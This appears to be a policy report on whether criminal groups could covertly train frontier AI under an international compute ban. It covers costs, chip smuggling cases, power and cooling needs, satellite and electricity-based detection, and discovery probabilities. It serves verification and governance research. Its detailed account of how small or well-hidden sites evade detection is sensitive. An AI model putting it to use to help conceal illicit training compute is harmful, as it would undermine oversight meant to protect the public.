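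Almost every group in the table could afford a training run above the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, so a ban at that level can't rely on cost to keep criminals out and has to control the chips. Only large cartels, the bigger scam syndicates and possibly an armed group that governs territory could afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, about half the size of the GPT-4 run. Only a group with a hoard on the scale of the Prince Group's could pay for the largest known run. A cartel that set aside $450 million a year would need at least 13 years to save $6 billion.

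A patient group could lower the figures in the last column. The slow version of the largest known training run costs about $1 billion if the group buys its chips, which a rich cartel might just manage. But it leaves no room for experiments or mistakes, and under a global ban the group could not buy chips at legal prices.

Groups could also pool their money. Koroleva (2026), in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*, describes syndicates that now share financial and operational infrastructure across several kinds of crime. Delphine Schantz, the UNODC's regional representative, compares the arrangement to corporate franchising, with specialised departments for laundering, trafficking and data serving one network. Such a network could conceivably add an AI department, but it would be harder to fund than the existing services. Those have many customers who pay for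 each use, so a launderer recovers his costs within days and no client has to trust him for long. A training project would need several groups to pay large sums in advance and then wait years for a model that any one of them might steal by copying a file.

### Whether it would pay

A group that can afford a project may have better uses for the money. Suppose that a billion-dollar project takes three years and has a one-in-four chance of producing a useful model, and that the group could otherwise earn 30% a year on the same money. Then:

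break-even value = cost × (1 + return elsewhere)^years ÷ chance of success

$1 billion × 1.3³ ÷ 0.25 ≈ $8.8 billion

The finished model would have to be worth $8.8 billion to the group, more than a fifth of the combined yearly profit of all scam centres in Southeast Asia. The 30% and one-in-four figures are invented, and both might be generous. The formula mainly shows how quickly delay and the risk of failure increase the value the model would need to have.

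The return elsewhere could also be much lower than 30%. A cartel can't double its income by spending twice as much, because rivals and the limited number of cocaine buyers restrict its sales. Successful criminals therefore end up with more money than they can profitably reinvest in their own business. Prosecutors say that Chen and his associates spent some of theirs on yachts, private jets and a Picasso. To criminals with money to spare, an AI project might look like a reasonable gamble. If the return elsewhere were zero, the break-even value would fall to $4 billion.

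But only the improvement over other available models counts towards that value. A scam syndicate can already download an open-weight model for free and run it on two eight-chip servers that cost about $900,000, less than a thousandth of the price of the project. Or it can pay for access to a commercial model under a false name. To justify spending a billion dollars on its own model, the syndicate would have to earn billions more with it than with these alternatives. That seems unlikely in fraud, where the model would be used to write convincing messages in many languages. Syndicates that hold workers captive in compounds also have cheap labour, so automation would save them less.

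A group could afford a smaller run of 10^24 FLOP, but DeepSeek-R1 is free and took about four times as much training compute. The group would gain from its own run only if it were much better at training than DeepSeek was, or wanted something very specific. Even then, for most specific purposes, fine-tuning a free model would be cheaper than training one from scratch.

The calculation changes if the goal is AI far more capable than anything available. Investors cover enormous losses at AI companies because they think the eventual return could be even larger, and a criminal could believe the same. At a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, the billion-dollar project would break even if the result were worth about $220 billion, which people who expect superintelligence would consider a small sum. So ordinary criminal uses of AI don't provide a profit motive for the project, but someone convinced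 that a modest covert project might reach superintelligence could still have one.

Unlike legal investors, however, such a person couldn't sell shares in the project or advertise its product, so the group would have to make its money by using the model itself, for instance in hacking or financial trading. The group would also be risking its existing business along with the billion dollars. Scam compounds survive partly because local officials take bribes and foreign governments have other priorities, but governments that had banned large training runs because they feared human extinction would presumably treat an illegal one as an emergency.

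Groups that want something other than money don't need to pass this test. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, spent heavily on weapons with no prospect of profit. But the groups with the largest sums in the table all exist to make money. Ideological motives matter most for recruitment, which is discussed later.

### What criminal groups do build

Criminal groups invest in technology when it protects or enlarges an existing trade. Colombian traffickers have built low-riding boats and some true submarines in hidden jungle yards since the 1990s. A typical boat costs perhaps a million or two dollars and carries several tonnes of cocaine, so one successful voyage pays for it many times over. Los Zetas, a Mexican cartel, set up a private radio network over much of the country in the 2000s to coordinate its members and warn them about patrols. The Prince Group allegedly ran "phone farms", automated call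 centres with thousands of phones and millions of phone numbers. These projects take engineering skill, but the groups adapted existing technology and could build one boat, mast or room of phones at a time.

The closest criminal equivalent to a data centre is a cryptocurrency mine, a site full of computers that run calculations day and night to earn new coins. In September 2026, Mexican authorities raided one in Tlaola, a remote municipality in the mountains of Puebla. Mexico News Daily's *Authorities seize 300 computers from cryptomining farm siphoning power from Puebla grid* reported that the operators had illegally connected about 300 machines to a hydroelectric complex. In November, El Imparcial's *Puebla encuentra una segunda granja de criptomonedas en menos de dos meses* (2026) reported more than 1,000 machines at the same site.

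Investigators suspected that the mine was meant to launder money, according to Cyprus Mail's *Hidden crypto farm in Mexican mountains puts spotlight on cartel funding* (2026). Mining suits that purpose because criminals can spend dirty cash on machines and receive new coins with no criminal history. The cartel connection is also only a suspicion. If it is correct, someone with cartel money bought hundreds of specialised machines, took them up a mountain and ran them on stolen power. A small AI project would require several of the same practical steps.

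Drones detected heat from a second site about 4.3 kilometres away. Based on the Mexican Navy's account, Cuarto Poder's *Aseguran 50 equipos de criptomonedas al ejecutar cateo* reports that the site held 50 machines with a total of 100 graphics cards, along with cooling equipment, security cameras and a satellite connection.

These mines have roughly as many machines as a small training cluster. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 290 H100s about 100 days, or 100 of them about ten months. But a training run needs all its chips to work together and earns nothing until it has finished, whereas each mining machine works independently and earns coins from its first day. A mine's owner can therefore start with ten machines, add more from the proceeds, and lose only part of the income when some break or the police find one site.

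Mining also uses different hardware from AI training. Most machines built to mine bitcoin can do only the calculation bitcoin requires and are useless for AI. Graphics cards are more flexible, and a hobbyist can train a small model on one. But ordinary cards have much less memory than an H100 and lack the fast connections that let thousands of chips share one job. A cartel that wanted to move from mining to large-scale training would therefore have to replace nearly all its machines with chips that are much harder to buy.

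## Getting enough AI chips

Governments can control AI chips more easily than money, electricity or people, because few companies can make them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes the supply chain. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and a few others design the chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the high-bandwidth memory, which is the most expensive part of a chip. All these manufacturers need specialised equipment, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns onto silicon.

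The main exception is Huawei, whose Ascend chips come from a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A treaty that included China would cover Huawei too. A criminal group could not make its own chips, because a modern factory needs thousands of trained staff and several ASML machines that weigh 165 tons each.

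AI chips are also expensive and have few uses. An H100 cost about $34,000 at launch and isn't suited to phones or cars. Few buyers therefore need AI chips, and their orders are large enough to be worth recording. Ordinary chips are much harder to control because companies sell nearly a trillion of them a year (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Ukrainian investigators have found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them American, despite strict export controls.

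### A small share of a large supply

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI thinks that 12 to 16 million of these H100-equivalents were running, because new chips take months to install. Even the largest known training run would need less than a hundredth of what had been sold:

| Size of run | Chips to finish in 100 days | Chips to finish in two years |
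|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 (1 in 69,000) | 40 (1 in 500,000) |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 (1 in 6,900) | 400 (1 in 50,000) |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 146,000 (1 in 140) | 20,000 (1 in 1,000) |

Regulators enforcing a ban would therefore have to track nearly every chip. If they tracked 99% of the world's AI computing power, the remaining 1% would equal 200,000 H100s, enough to repeat the largest known run in about ten weeks. In practice that 1% would be scattered among many owners, and a covert group would have to find those owners and buy their chips without any of them reporting it.

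Most chips would be easy to count. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. This estimate relies on public information, and governments could demand sales records that outside researchers never see.

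The supply is also growing fast. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to two million H100s, nearly 14 times what the largest known training run would need to finish in 100 days. A ban that capped chip production would slow this growth, but more chips would already exist if the ban came later.

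Used chips are another likely source. Epoch AI found that developers stop training frontier models on a leading chip about four years after its release, though they still use it for other work. A group willing to train slowly could use chips that big companies no longer wanted, so a registry would have to track each chip until it was destroyed.

### What smugglers have managed

The best evidence on whether people can get chips against a government's wishes comes from China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a large black market has developed in response. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

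Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported missing or diverted, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted for false or exaggerated claims and scaled the total up for undetected smuggling. Its central guess was that a quarter of the trade had been detected, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each probably sold in a year. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000.

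Other estimates are similar, but they share some of the same evidence, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) also found 132 online listings in China, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth. An analyst at ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also borrowed from the CNAS model.

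Customs records provide more independent evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

In the largest court case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro in March 2026 with arranging to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. He pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Supermicro. They allege that most of the orders went to China, but the indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that arrived there. Epoch AI estimates that the whole scheme involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the number needed to complete the largest known training run in 100 days.

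Smaller cases had mixed results. In Florida, prosecutors said a fake property company helped ship 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two more attempts, involving ten supercomputers and 50 newer chips. In another case, according to Gerut, three people allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in 2023 and claimed the users were in Thailand. A company's compliance checks stopped the sale, and a later order for 500 servers also failed.

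In September 2026 the New York Times reported on a bigger, largely legal trade. According to Asia Times' summary of the investigation, the Californian server maker Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia in under two years. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips. The machines ultimately served Chinese customers, including Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

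Aivres is partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese company on an American blacklist, but was not on the list itself. The Wall Street Journal had reported earlier that some Aivres servers went on to China. Chinese companies could also legally rent computing power from data centres abroad. A ban that controlled who owned chips but not who rented them would have the same gap.

### Whether a cartel could do the same

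These cases show that people can move chips worth billions of dollars in defiance of the American government. But most of the known buyers face little risk from their own governments. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, and the purchases appeared in government records.

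Selling these chips is not illegal within China, as Epoch AI points out, so dealers can advertise. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each easily found dozens of them. The smuggler's risk ends when the chips cross the border, but under a global ban, a cartel would be at risk as long as it ran the chips. Its suppliers could also no longer advertise.

Late discovery would also harm a cartel more than it harms a buyer in China. Investigators often learn about a shipment months or years afterwards, when they catch a repeat offender and check the records of earlier deals. By then, American officials can do nothing about chips in a Chinese data centre. But if the chips were in a cartel's warehouse in a country that had joined the ban, old records could lead inspectors to them halfway through a two-year training run.

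The scale of the trade also depends heavily on a few large companies. Epoch AI lists 12 cases in which chips allegedly left the legal supply chain, and two of them account for about nine-tenths of the computing power. One is the Supermicro case, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may not have gone to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for that. In both cases, the importer could buy so many chips because it looked like an ordinary large customer in a booming market. Under a ban on frontier training, an unknown company that ordered 100,000 chips would be much more conspicuous.

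Seven of the other ten cases involve more than 290 chips, enough for a 10^24 FLOP run in 100 days, and three of those involve more than the 2,900 needed for 10^25. Some of the sellers were individual brokers. Dealers typically charged one and a half to two times the normal price, so a group paying double would need roughly $30 million to equip the smaller run and $300 million for the larger. A large cartel could easily pay the first sum and might manage the second. Prices would presumably rise under a ban because sellers would risk more.

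The hard part would be getting someone in the legal supply chain to hand over the chips, which cartels would try to do with bribes and front companies, as they do in other trades. Moving the hardware would be easier. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers for the smaller run would weigh around five tonnes, and cartels already move cocaine in loads of that size.

Criminals might also buy chips before a ban began. The rules these smugglers broke are mainly meant to keep chips from China and a few other countries, and a seller has little reason to suspect a customer elsewhere with a plausible business. Judging by the evidence from China, criminals could probably acquire hundreds of chips under a ban, and perhaps a few thousand. But nobody has shown that they could get the 20,000 needed for even the slow version of the largest known training run without backing from a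 big company or a government.

### What a ban would add

Current export controls mostly govern sales. A ban would follow the chips afterwards as well. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals for AI agreements. They asked which measures would still work as the amount of computing power needed for a violation fell:

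| Measure | What it should prevent | Whether it lasts as the required compute falls |
|---|---|---|
| Registering new chips and tracking them from factory to data centre | Sales to unregistered buyers | Yes, though thefts in transit would matter more |
| Refusing transfers to anyone outside the system | Resale to outsiders | Yes |
| Inspecting chip factories and controlling their equipment | Secret production | For now; it weakens once simpler factories are good enough |
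| Inspecting registered data centres and checking their customers | Prohibited training on known chips | Yes, at a rising cost |
| Searching for undeclared chips | Training on old stock | No, this fails first |

Authorities can generally keep control of chips they already know about, even in small numbers, but struggle to find the ones they have missed. If tracking worked from the first day, the hidden stock could only shrink, as chips broke or inspectors found them. The most dangerous period would be the start, when owners had to declare their chips and a dishonest owner could leave some out. The next section covers how inspectors might find an undeclared site.

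Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible, not legal obstacles, commercial resistance or disputes over sovereignty, and they assume that governments carry out each measure properly. But a registry's reliability depends on the officials who maintain it, and cartels would try to bribe them. A false entry would be harder to sustain if the manufacturer, the data centre and a foreign inspectorate each kept their own records, because a cartel would have to corrupt all of them.

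Location checks would help show whether a chip was still where its owner said. In the usual proposal, the chip answers a signal from a computer at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. This can reveal that a chip has left the country but not which building it is in. It also requires secure features that many older chips lack. A stolen chip could stay offline, but the authorities would know from the missing replies that something was wrong.

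Customer checks have already stopped some sales, including the $170 million order in the alleged Thai scheme. Inspections have a weaker record. Epoch AI mentions a broker whose $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation in person, yet Epoch lists all 2,400 chips as diverted. One visit shows only that the chips were there on that day, so a ban would need repeated inspections.

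The United States already has some of these rules. Scott Alexander points out in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that in January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and ensure that those customers verified the identities of their own customers. The rules also covered physical security and independent testing of chips. They were part of a policy for selling certain chips to China, so they fall far short of a worldwide register. That January, the House of Representatives also voted 369 to 22 to extend export controls to chips rented over the internet, but by September the bill had not become law.

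### Why chips are unlike uranium

Supporters of chip controls often cite the international system for monitoring uranium, but critics say the comparison is misleading. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, making bombs and generating electricity, and inspectors can monitor enrichment plants and reactors without tracking how people use the electricity. AI chips are more like the electricity, because thousands of businesses use them for purposes unrelated to dangerous AI.

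These critics say no one knows how to identify dangerous uses without intruding on everyone else's privacy. They also say that whoever ran the system would have great power over an important resource, and might use it to entrench an authoritarian government. They argue that strict controls could therefore create risks as serious as the ones they were meant to prevent.

Alexander compares chip rules to those on Xanax and Adderall, and thinks most of the burden would fall on chip factories and very large companies. He estimates that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile for regulatory annoyance to the 95th. This is a fair answer to concerns about burden for people who never buy AI chips, but a weaker one for a university or small company that uses them every day and does not want inspectors looking at its work.

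The privacy problem critics raise matters less for catching a cartel with its own hidden cluster. Inspectors would not have to find out what the chips were computing, because keeping that many unregistered would already be illegal. The problem would apply if the cartel rented chips in a registered data centre under a false name. A very large training run would still stand out, since it occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but a run on a few dozen chips could look much like ordinary business, and inspectors might have to examine every customer's work to catch it.

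The uranium comparison is also imperfect for reasons unrelated to privacy. Chips emit no radiation that border detectors could pick up. On the other hand, many countries have uranium deposits, while TSMC fabricates nearly every advanced AI chip.

### Using other hardware

A group that couldn't get AI chips might try to combine many ordinary ones. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model this way would take about 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, or hundreds of millions of devices. Criminals hijack other people's computers over the internet, but the largest hijacked networks have had perhaps tens of millions of machines. Like the graphics cards in cryptocurrency mines, the devices would also have too little memory and slow connections.

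A smaller model would need fewer devices, and production of consumer hardware could grow. Alexander expects it to reach double its current level in the mid-2030s without an AI-driven economic boom. If production were heading for that level, Plan A would cap and trade the output of ordinary chips, redesign them so they could not train AI, or both. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse consumer chips, so their fairly optimistic conclusions about tracking apply only to specialised hardware.

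Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, written for MIRI, Rahman (2026) estimates that the hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP and $3.8 billion for 10^26. According to Alexander, the largest distributed run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. If frontier scale means the largest known run, that is around 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or half the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The distributed run also used specialised AI chips, so a cartel that scattered its hardware to avoid attention would still have to buy the chips that a ban would track.

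## Power, buildings and the chance of being found

A group that bought the chips would also need a building, enough electricity, and cooling. Nvidia lists the maximum power use of a server with eight H100s as about 10.2 kilowatts, or almost 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and electrical losses raise this to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip in an efficient building, slightly more than an average American home uses.

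The table applies that figure to three projects from the earlier cost estimates and compares them with Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 2 is the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, and its computing equipment can draw 1,246 megawatts.

| Project | Chips | Power | Roughly comparable to | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 146,000 | 204 megawatts | A quarter of San Diego | One-seventh |
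| 5 × 10^26 FLOP in two years | 20,000 | 28 megawatts | Over half of Albany, New York | One-fiftieth |
| 10^24 FLOP in 100 days | 300 | 0.4 megawatts | A large supermarket | One three-thousandth |

These figures could be off by about 30% in either direction. A makeshift site would waste more power on cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) allows an extra 40% for cooling and other overheads at sites outside the biggest cloud companies, which would mean 1.8 kilowatts a chip. But newer chips do more computing with the same power. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the first 110,000 Blackwell chips at that site had the computing power of 278,000 H100s and used 239 megawatts, or 0.86 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent before cooling.

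### Cooling and electricity supply

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site needs roughly as much cooling as it has power. In September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 outdoor chillers at Colossus 2, enough to cool about 200 megawatts, the amount the fastest project in the table would need. The owner, a rich company with no need to hide, had started clearing land at the end of February and probably had the first chips running by mid-October. That is almost eight months, even though it began with an existing building.

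A 200-megawatt site normally needs its own high-voltage line and substation. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the lines that supply plants of this size, and they doubt that any large data centre runs on buried lines. A 28-megawatt site needs a grid connection like that of a big factory. The smallest project could run on the kind of supply many ordinary businesses have.

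The other option is to generate electricity on site. Colossus 2 got its power quickly from gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. A group without a gas pipeline would probably depend on diesel, and a generator burns about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the 0.4-megawatt site would need a 35,000-litre tanker delivery every two weeks, the 28-megawatt site nearly five a day, and the 200-megawatt site about 35 a day.

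A group that holds territory could do better. Islamic State controlled the Tabqa dam in Syria from 2014 to 2017, and the dam had a rated capacity of around 800 megawatts, four times what the fastest project would need. Such a group could also provide land, guards and a building without asking anyone's permission. It would still have to import chips, transformers, chillers and network equipment, and find engineers to keep everything running. It would also be in one of the most closely watched places on earth. Cartels rarely control a power station, but they can bribe or threaten people who work at one, and the suspected cartel mine in Puebla took its electricity from a hydroelectric complex.

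### Illegal cryptocurrency mines

Illegal cryptocurrency mines are the closest thing to a test of whether criminals can hide a building full of computers. Malaysia's national utility found 13,827 premises stealing electricity for mining between 2020 and August 2025, according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). The thefts cost about $1.1 billion, an average of $80,000 per site. Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026) gives a more recent loss of RM700 million a year. If a stolen kilowatt-hour is worth half a ringgit, roughly what a business pays, that is equivalent to 160 megawatts running day and night. All the illegal miners in Malaysia together would then be using less power than the fastest project in the table.

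Unlicensed mining is a bigger problem in Iran, where officials estimate that it uses more than 1,400 megawatts, according to Traders Union's *Iran launches nationwide raids to protect power grid from miners*. IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* reports that the head of the national grid company has suggested up to 3,000. Either figure is more than the computing equipment at Colossus 2 can draw. But the individual mines are tiny. WANA's *Iran ranks fourth in global cryptocurrency mining* gives totals for 104 illegal mines in Tehran province, which work out to an average of 14 machines and 32 kilowatts each.

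The largest illegal mines that police have reported are much bigger than this, though still smaller than the 28-megawatt site:

- Tehran police found more than 7,000 machines in an abandoned factory, according to IranWire. At the provincial average of 2.3 kilowatts each, they would have used 16 megawatts. The police chief's own estimate, up to 4% of Iran's electricity, is about a hundred times too high.
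- Venezuelan authorities seized about 4,000 machines in Maracay that were reportedly using 8 to 10 megawatts, according to Value the Markets' *Venezuela Cracks Down on Illegal Bitcoin Mining Operations*.
- In Paraguay, officials shut down a site with 2,738 machines and transformers for about 7 megawatts. The Buenos Aires Times (2024) called it the country's largest such operation to date.

Each of these sites had enough power for the 2,900 H100s that could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in 100 days, but none had enough for 20,000. Police can only report the mines they find, so there may have been larger ones.

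How long a crypto mine lasts seems to depend on who protects it. In July 2026, police in Johor, Malaysia, raided four rented premises with 71 machines that had been running for about a month, according to Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026). The SBU, Ukraine's security service, closed a mine in rented warehouses after three months. The Tehran miners were still fitting out their factory when police arrived.

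In Kazakhstan, by contrast, utility employees illegally sold more than $16 million of electricity to crypto-mining companies over two years before investigators stopped them, according to Bitcoinist's *Kazakhstan*. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, that averages about 18 megawatts, not far below what the two-year project would need, although several mines shared it. A nationwide inspection had earlier found more than 100 illegal mines. OCCRP's *Kazakhstan Arrests 23 for Running Crypto Crime Ring* reports that their operators included a former chairman of the state gas company and a former head of the national police's drug crime department.

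Many cryptocurrency miners are caught because they steal electricity. A utility can detect theft by comparing the power it sends down a line with what the meters on that line record, and Malaysia's utility has added smart meters and a database of suspects. But a covert AI project would have little reason to steal. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, an installed H100 uses about $1,200 of electricity a year, compared with a purchase price of around $50,000. A group that paid its bills would attract less attention, so the miners' record may overstate its risk of being found.

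Other differences make the AI project harder. Miners can buy their machines openly in most countries, and most police forces treat an illegal mine as an ordinary theft. Governments enforcing an AI ban would track the chips and search much harder. Miners also lose much less than an AI project would when police find a site.

### What inspectors could see

Researchers with no special access can learn a lot about large data centres from satellite images. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on four buildings at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia and estimated that they could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They ruled out a group of nearly identical buildings nearby because those had far fewer cooling towers. Water vapour above one tower and blurred fan blades on others showed that the equipment was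 running. Infrared images can also show the heat a site gives off.

Satellite detection works less well as sites shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor and rarely has large cooling towers. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive cooling equipment. The two-year version of the largest known run is therefore large enough for satellites to detect reliably, but the smallest project in the table is not.

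The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may be better at finding small data centres.

Searching a country for a data centre is also harder than recognising one in a picture. Epoch AI, which usually starts from company announcements, news and permits, finds sites below 100 megawatts harder to locate. Its list of large sites accounted for only 15% of the world's AI chips when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote their paper. Few of the rest were secret, but a search for big, well-documented buildings could miss many of them.

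Electricity records could also help inspectors find a training run, because it uses nearly the same amount of power around the clock, while most businesses use less at night. Smelters, chemical plants, cold stores and legal cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, so inspectors would have to rule them out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to visit. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use about that much. A site that generated its own power would not appear in these records, but inspectors could look for its fuel deliveries and exhaust heat.

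Purchases leave records too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' documents could reveal a hidden site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring. A small project leaves less of both kinds of evidence because it buys less and can use more standard equipment. Inspectors can visit a site to confirm a suspicion, but they cannot visit every warehouse, and Baker and colleagues expect them to struggle against a well-hidden site with strict security.

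Informants may offer the best chance of finding a small site, because any employee, landlord or supplier could report it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends anonymous reporting channels, and Iran already pays for tips about illegal cryptocurrency mines.

Deliberate concealment makes all these estimates less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, but they do not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips from the factory than rely on finding secret buildings.

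### How the risk adds up

A covert site has to stay hidden every month until the run is finished. If p is the chance of discovery in any one month, and n is the number of months, then:

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At 5% a month, the chance after two years is 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure. The table shows how much depends on it:

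| Monthly chance of discovery | After 100 days | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 11% | 21% | 45% |
| 5% | 16% | 46% | 71% | 95% |
| 10% | 29% | 72% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 52% | 93% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) puts the target for nuclear safeguards at roughly a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of material. To match that for a two-year training run, inspectors would need a 9% chance of finding it each month. For a 100-day run, they would need about a 50% chance each month.

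A group could therefore cut its risk by finishing sooner, but a faster run needs more chips and power, which raises the monthly chance of discovery. If the two-year version of the largest run faced a 5% monthly risk, the 100-day version would have the same overall risk at 31% a month. If the monthly risk also applied during eight months of construction at each site, the slow project would have an 81% overall chance of discovery, and the fast one would reach that level at less than 14% a month. A 200-megawatt site with its own power line would very likely face a higher monthly risk than that, so the slower run is probably safer at this size.

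A small run is probably less likely to be found if it is fast. Neither 300 chips nor 40 would be visible from above, so a group that could get 300 without attracting attention would gain little by running fewer for two years. Such a group might be at most risk of being found when it buys the chips, which the formula does not cover.

Experiments would make the project much longer, and the 20,000-chip version could take nine years. Over that time, even a 1% chance of being found each month would add up to 66%.

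The formula also assumes that every site has the same chance of being found each month, but some sites are much better hidden than others. Suppose that half of all covert sites face a monthly risk of 0.5% and the other half 9.5%. The average is still 5%, but after two years inspectors would have found only 51% of the sites, because most of the well-hidden half would escape detection.

Several groups might also try at once. If ten groups each had a 29% chance of staying hidden for two years, and their chances were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one succeeded. With two groups, the chance would be 50%. Few groups could gather 20,000 chips, so there would probably be few attempts at the largest runs. There could be many more attempts at runs of 10^24 FLOP, and a ban that relied on finding every such site would probably fail.

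### What happens after discovery

In a country that had joined the ban, the usual response would be a police raid. The two-year project would have about 2,500 eight-chip servers weighing 325 tonnes in total, too much to move overnight after a warning from a bribed officer, though the servers from the 300-chip site would fit on one truck. Police could also stop the two-year project by cutting off its power.

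A raid may still miss the people in charge. Malaysian authorities carried out 3,049 raids on illegal cryptocurrency mines between 2022 and May 2026 and seized 75,578 machines, according to ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). They made only 629 arrests, about one for every five raids. In the Johor case, the three suspects were a manager and two technicians (The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026)). If the owners of an AI project escaped a raid, they would lose very expensive chips, but they could resume training once they obtained more, provided they had kept a copy of the partly trained weights elsewhere.

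Sanctions would be less effective against a site that already had its equipment, although they could freeze the group's money and deter suppliers of spare parts. If the local government could not or would not act, other governments might turn to sabotage or force. Damaging the transformers or the cooling would be enough to halt a training run. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2010, and Israel bombed unfinished reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

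A state can discourage such attacks by threatening to retaliate with its army, its allies or, in a few cases, nuclear weapons. A cartel or a scam syndicate has much less to threaten a foreign government with, and its host government might welcome help against it. But it still has some protection. In October 2019, Mexican forces captured a son of the drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán in Culiacán, then released him the same day because cartel gunmen had taken over much of the city. A site inside a scam compound would also have hundreds of captive workers around it, which would make bombing hard to justify. And if the host government objected, an attack could start a conflict with that state.

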